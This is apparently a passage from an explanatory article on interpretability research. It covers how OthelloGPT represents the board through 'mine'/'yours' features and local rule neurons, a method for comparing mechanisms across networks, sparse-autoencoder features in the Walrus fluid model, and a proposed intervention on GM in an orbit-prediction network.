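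Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the difficulty came from the choice of variables. The network stored whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never above 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

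Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it's yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour. Still, the same function converts mine/yours to black/white on every move of every game, with the turn as its only extra input.

*How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) compared these scores with a prediction that ignores whether discs have changed sides. That prediction still gets a large part of the board right. The linear probe for black and white, at 74.5%, did worse than it. The probe for "mine" and "yours", at 98.6%, accounted for 92% of what the prediction left unexplained.

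The network also uses this board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, because they followed the original board. With the edit, the average was 0.10. The edit had the predicted effect across 1,000 test positions, including boards the network had never been trained on.

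### Local rules beneath the board

We can find a coherent board in the network without knowing how the network calculates it. A person would update the board with one rule, flipping the enclosed discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to do this step by step. A game can last 60 moves and their transformer had eight layers, so it must take shortcuts.

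*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such shortcut, which Lin and colleagues found in 2024. When a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is a heuristic in the strict sense, because it doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4 and so can be wrong. If B4, C4 and D4 are all "mine" and E4 is empty, a move to A4 flips none of them, so the rule shifts them in the wrong direction and other neurons have to correct it.

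To see how common local rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares of the board. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row predicted the activations of 913 of the layer's 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons respond when a specific line of discs makes a specific move legal.

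They then switched off the neurons for one line at a time, such as a diagonal that made H3 legal, and checked whether the network still predicted the move. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that line, compared with 0.8% of control positions, where a different line made the same move legal. So the neurons do what the trees describe, but the network usually had other ways to find the move.

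The other half of the layer's neurons don't fit such rules. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar, who found circuits that track ownership changes across the whole board and aren't rule-based. The network doesn't always calculate the board first. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average.

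So a coherent representation can rest on a patchwork of calculations. Under the working definition, the network's state is close to one φ for all games, even though the network calculates φ with many local rules. A neuron that detects one diagonal next to H3 implements a correct special case of the rules of Othello, and a network with such neurons for every line on the board applies the whole rule. The A4 neuron, however, is wrong in some positions, so the result depends on whether other neurons correct its errors. In both cases, training has to produce each local rule separately, and the network will make an error in a position that needs a missing one. Something similar may explain why Othello networks that represented the board almost perfectly still had modest scores on the inductive bias probe, though nobody has shown this.

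### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

These studies took a lot of manual work, and each began with a guess about what the network was doing. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share a mechanism without first describing it:

1. Find the components that each network needs for the task.
2. Make variants of each network by changing the components that it doesn't need. The variants should keep the original's mechanism.
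3. Check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map converts one into the other.
4. Repeat this n times in both directions, and let s be the number of times that the network's own variant was at least as close. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the mechanisms differ, a network's own variant should always be closer, so s is 2n and the score is 0. If the mechanisms are the same, its own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1.

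Sun and Toneva checked the method on transformers that they had programmed to use known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches. Sun and Toneva also applied the method to language models that had to complete sentences with the right name. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier manual studies.

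The same method could compare one network with itself in two contexts. Sun and Toneva did something similar when they compared how GPT-2 predicts different kinds of word with how it identifies parts of speech. For an orbit network, we could treat its behaviour around light stars and around heavy stars as two networks. Because the comparison allows only linear maps between activations, a network that uses Newton's variables would score low against one that uses Kepler's, even though both apply the same law. This is less of a problem within a single network, because switching from one set of variables to the other would itself be a change of mechanism.

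### Features in a physics model

Researchers have only begun to apply such methods to large physics models. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied Walrus, a model trained to forecast many kinds of fluid and other continuous matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had more than 20,000 features, so they chose which to examine using enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling.

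Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, with different parameter values. Some features played similar roles in different set-ups, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond neatly to the quantities that physicists use. The researchers call this "piecewise consistency". They also connected some of Walrus's forecasting errors, such as structures that were too spread out or too concentrated, to changes in which features were active.

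A patchwork would produce this pattern, but a single law might too. A sparse autoencoder can split one continuous quantity, such as speed, into separate features for slow, medium and fast flow. Different features would then be active in different set-ups even if Walrus used speed in the same way throughout. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald warn that the pattern may partly come from the autoencoder or from studying only one layer. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to change the features and check whether the forecasts change in the physically correct way in every set-up.

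### An intervention for orbits

For an orbit network, the natural quantity to change is GM, the context constant. We could find the part of the activations that encodes GM using only stars below two solar masses, then use that same part to swap GM between other systems, including heavier stars, more elongated orbits and both lengths of time step.

The predicted effect depends on the network's variables, so we have to work it out in advance. Take a planet on a circular orbit 1 AU from a Sun-like star, with weekly observations, and overwrite GM with the value for a star of four solar masses:

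- **Newton's variables.** Position and velocity stay the same, and the star pulls four times as hard. The predicted next position moves about 0.022 AU closer to the star, or one and a half of the 0.014 AU bins in the orbit study.
- **Kepler's variables.** The ellipse and the planet's place on it stay the same, and the period halves. The planet moves twice as far along its orbit in the week, which puts it about 0.12 AU, or eight bins, ahead.

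A linear probe may read GM equally well from both networks, but the intervention would show which variables each network uses in its calculations. It would also reveal a patchwork of rules. If the swap moved the planet by the right amount around light stars but had no effect around heavy ones, the network would be using something else for heavy stars, however accurate its forecasts were.

The test would be weak at 5 AU, where the Newtonian shift is 25 times smaller than at 1 AU, about a sixteenth of a bin. We would need to measure small changes in the probabilities that the network gives to neighbouring bins, or use the six-month steps. A network with several copies of GM might not respond unless we overwrite all of them, so a failure in every context would be inconclusive, though a failure in only some contexts would be more informative. No published study of the orbit transformer appears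 to include such an intervention.
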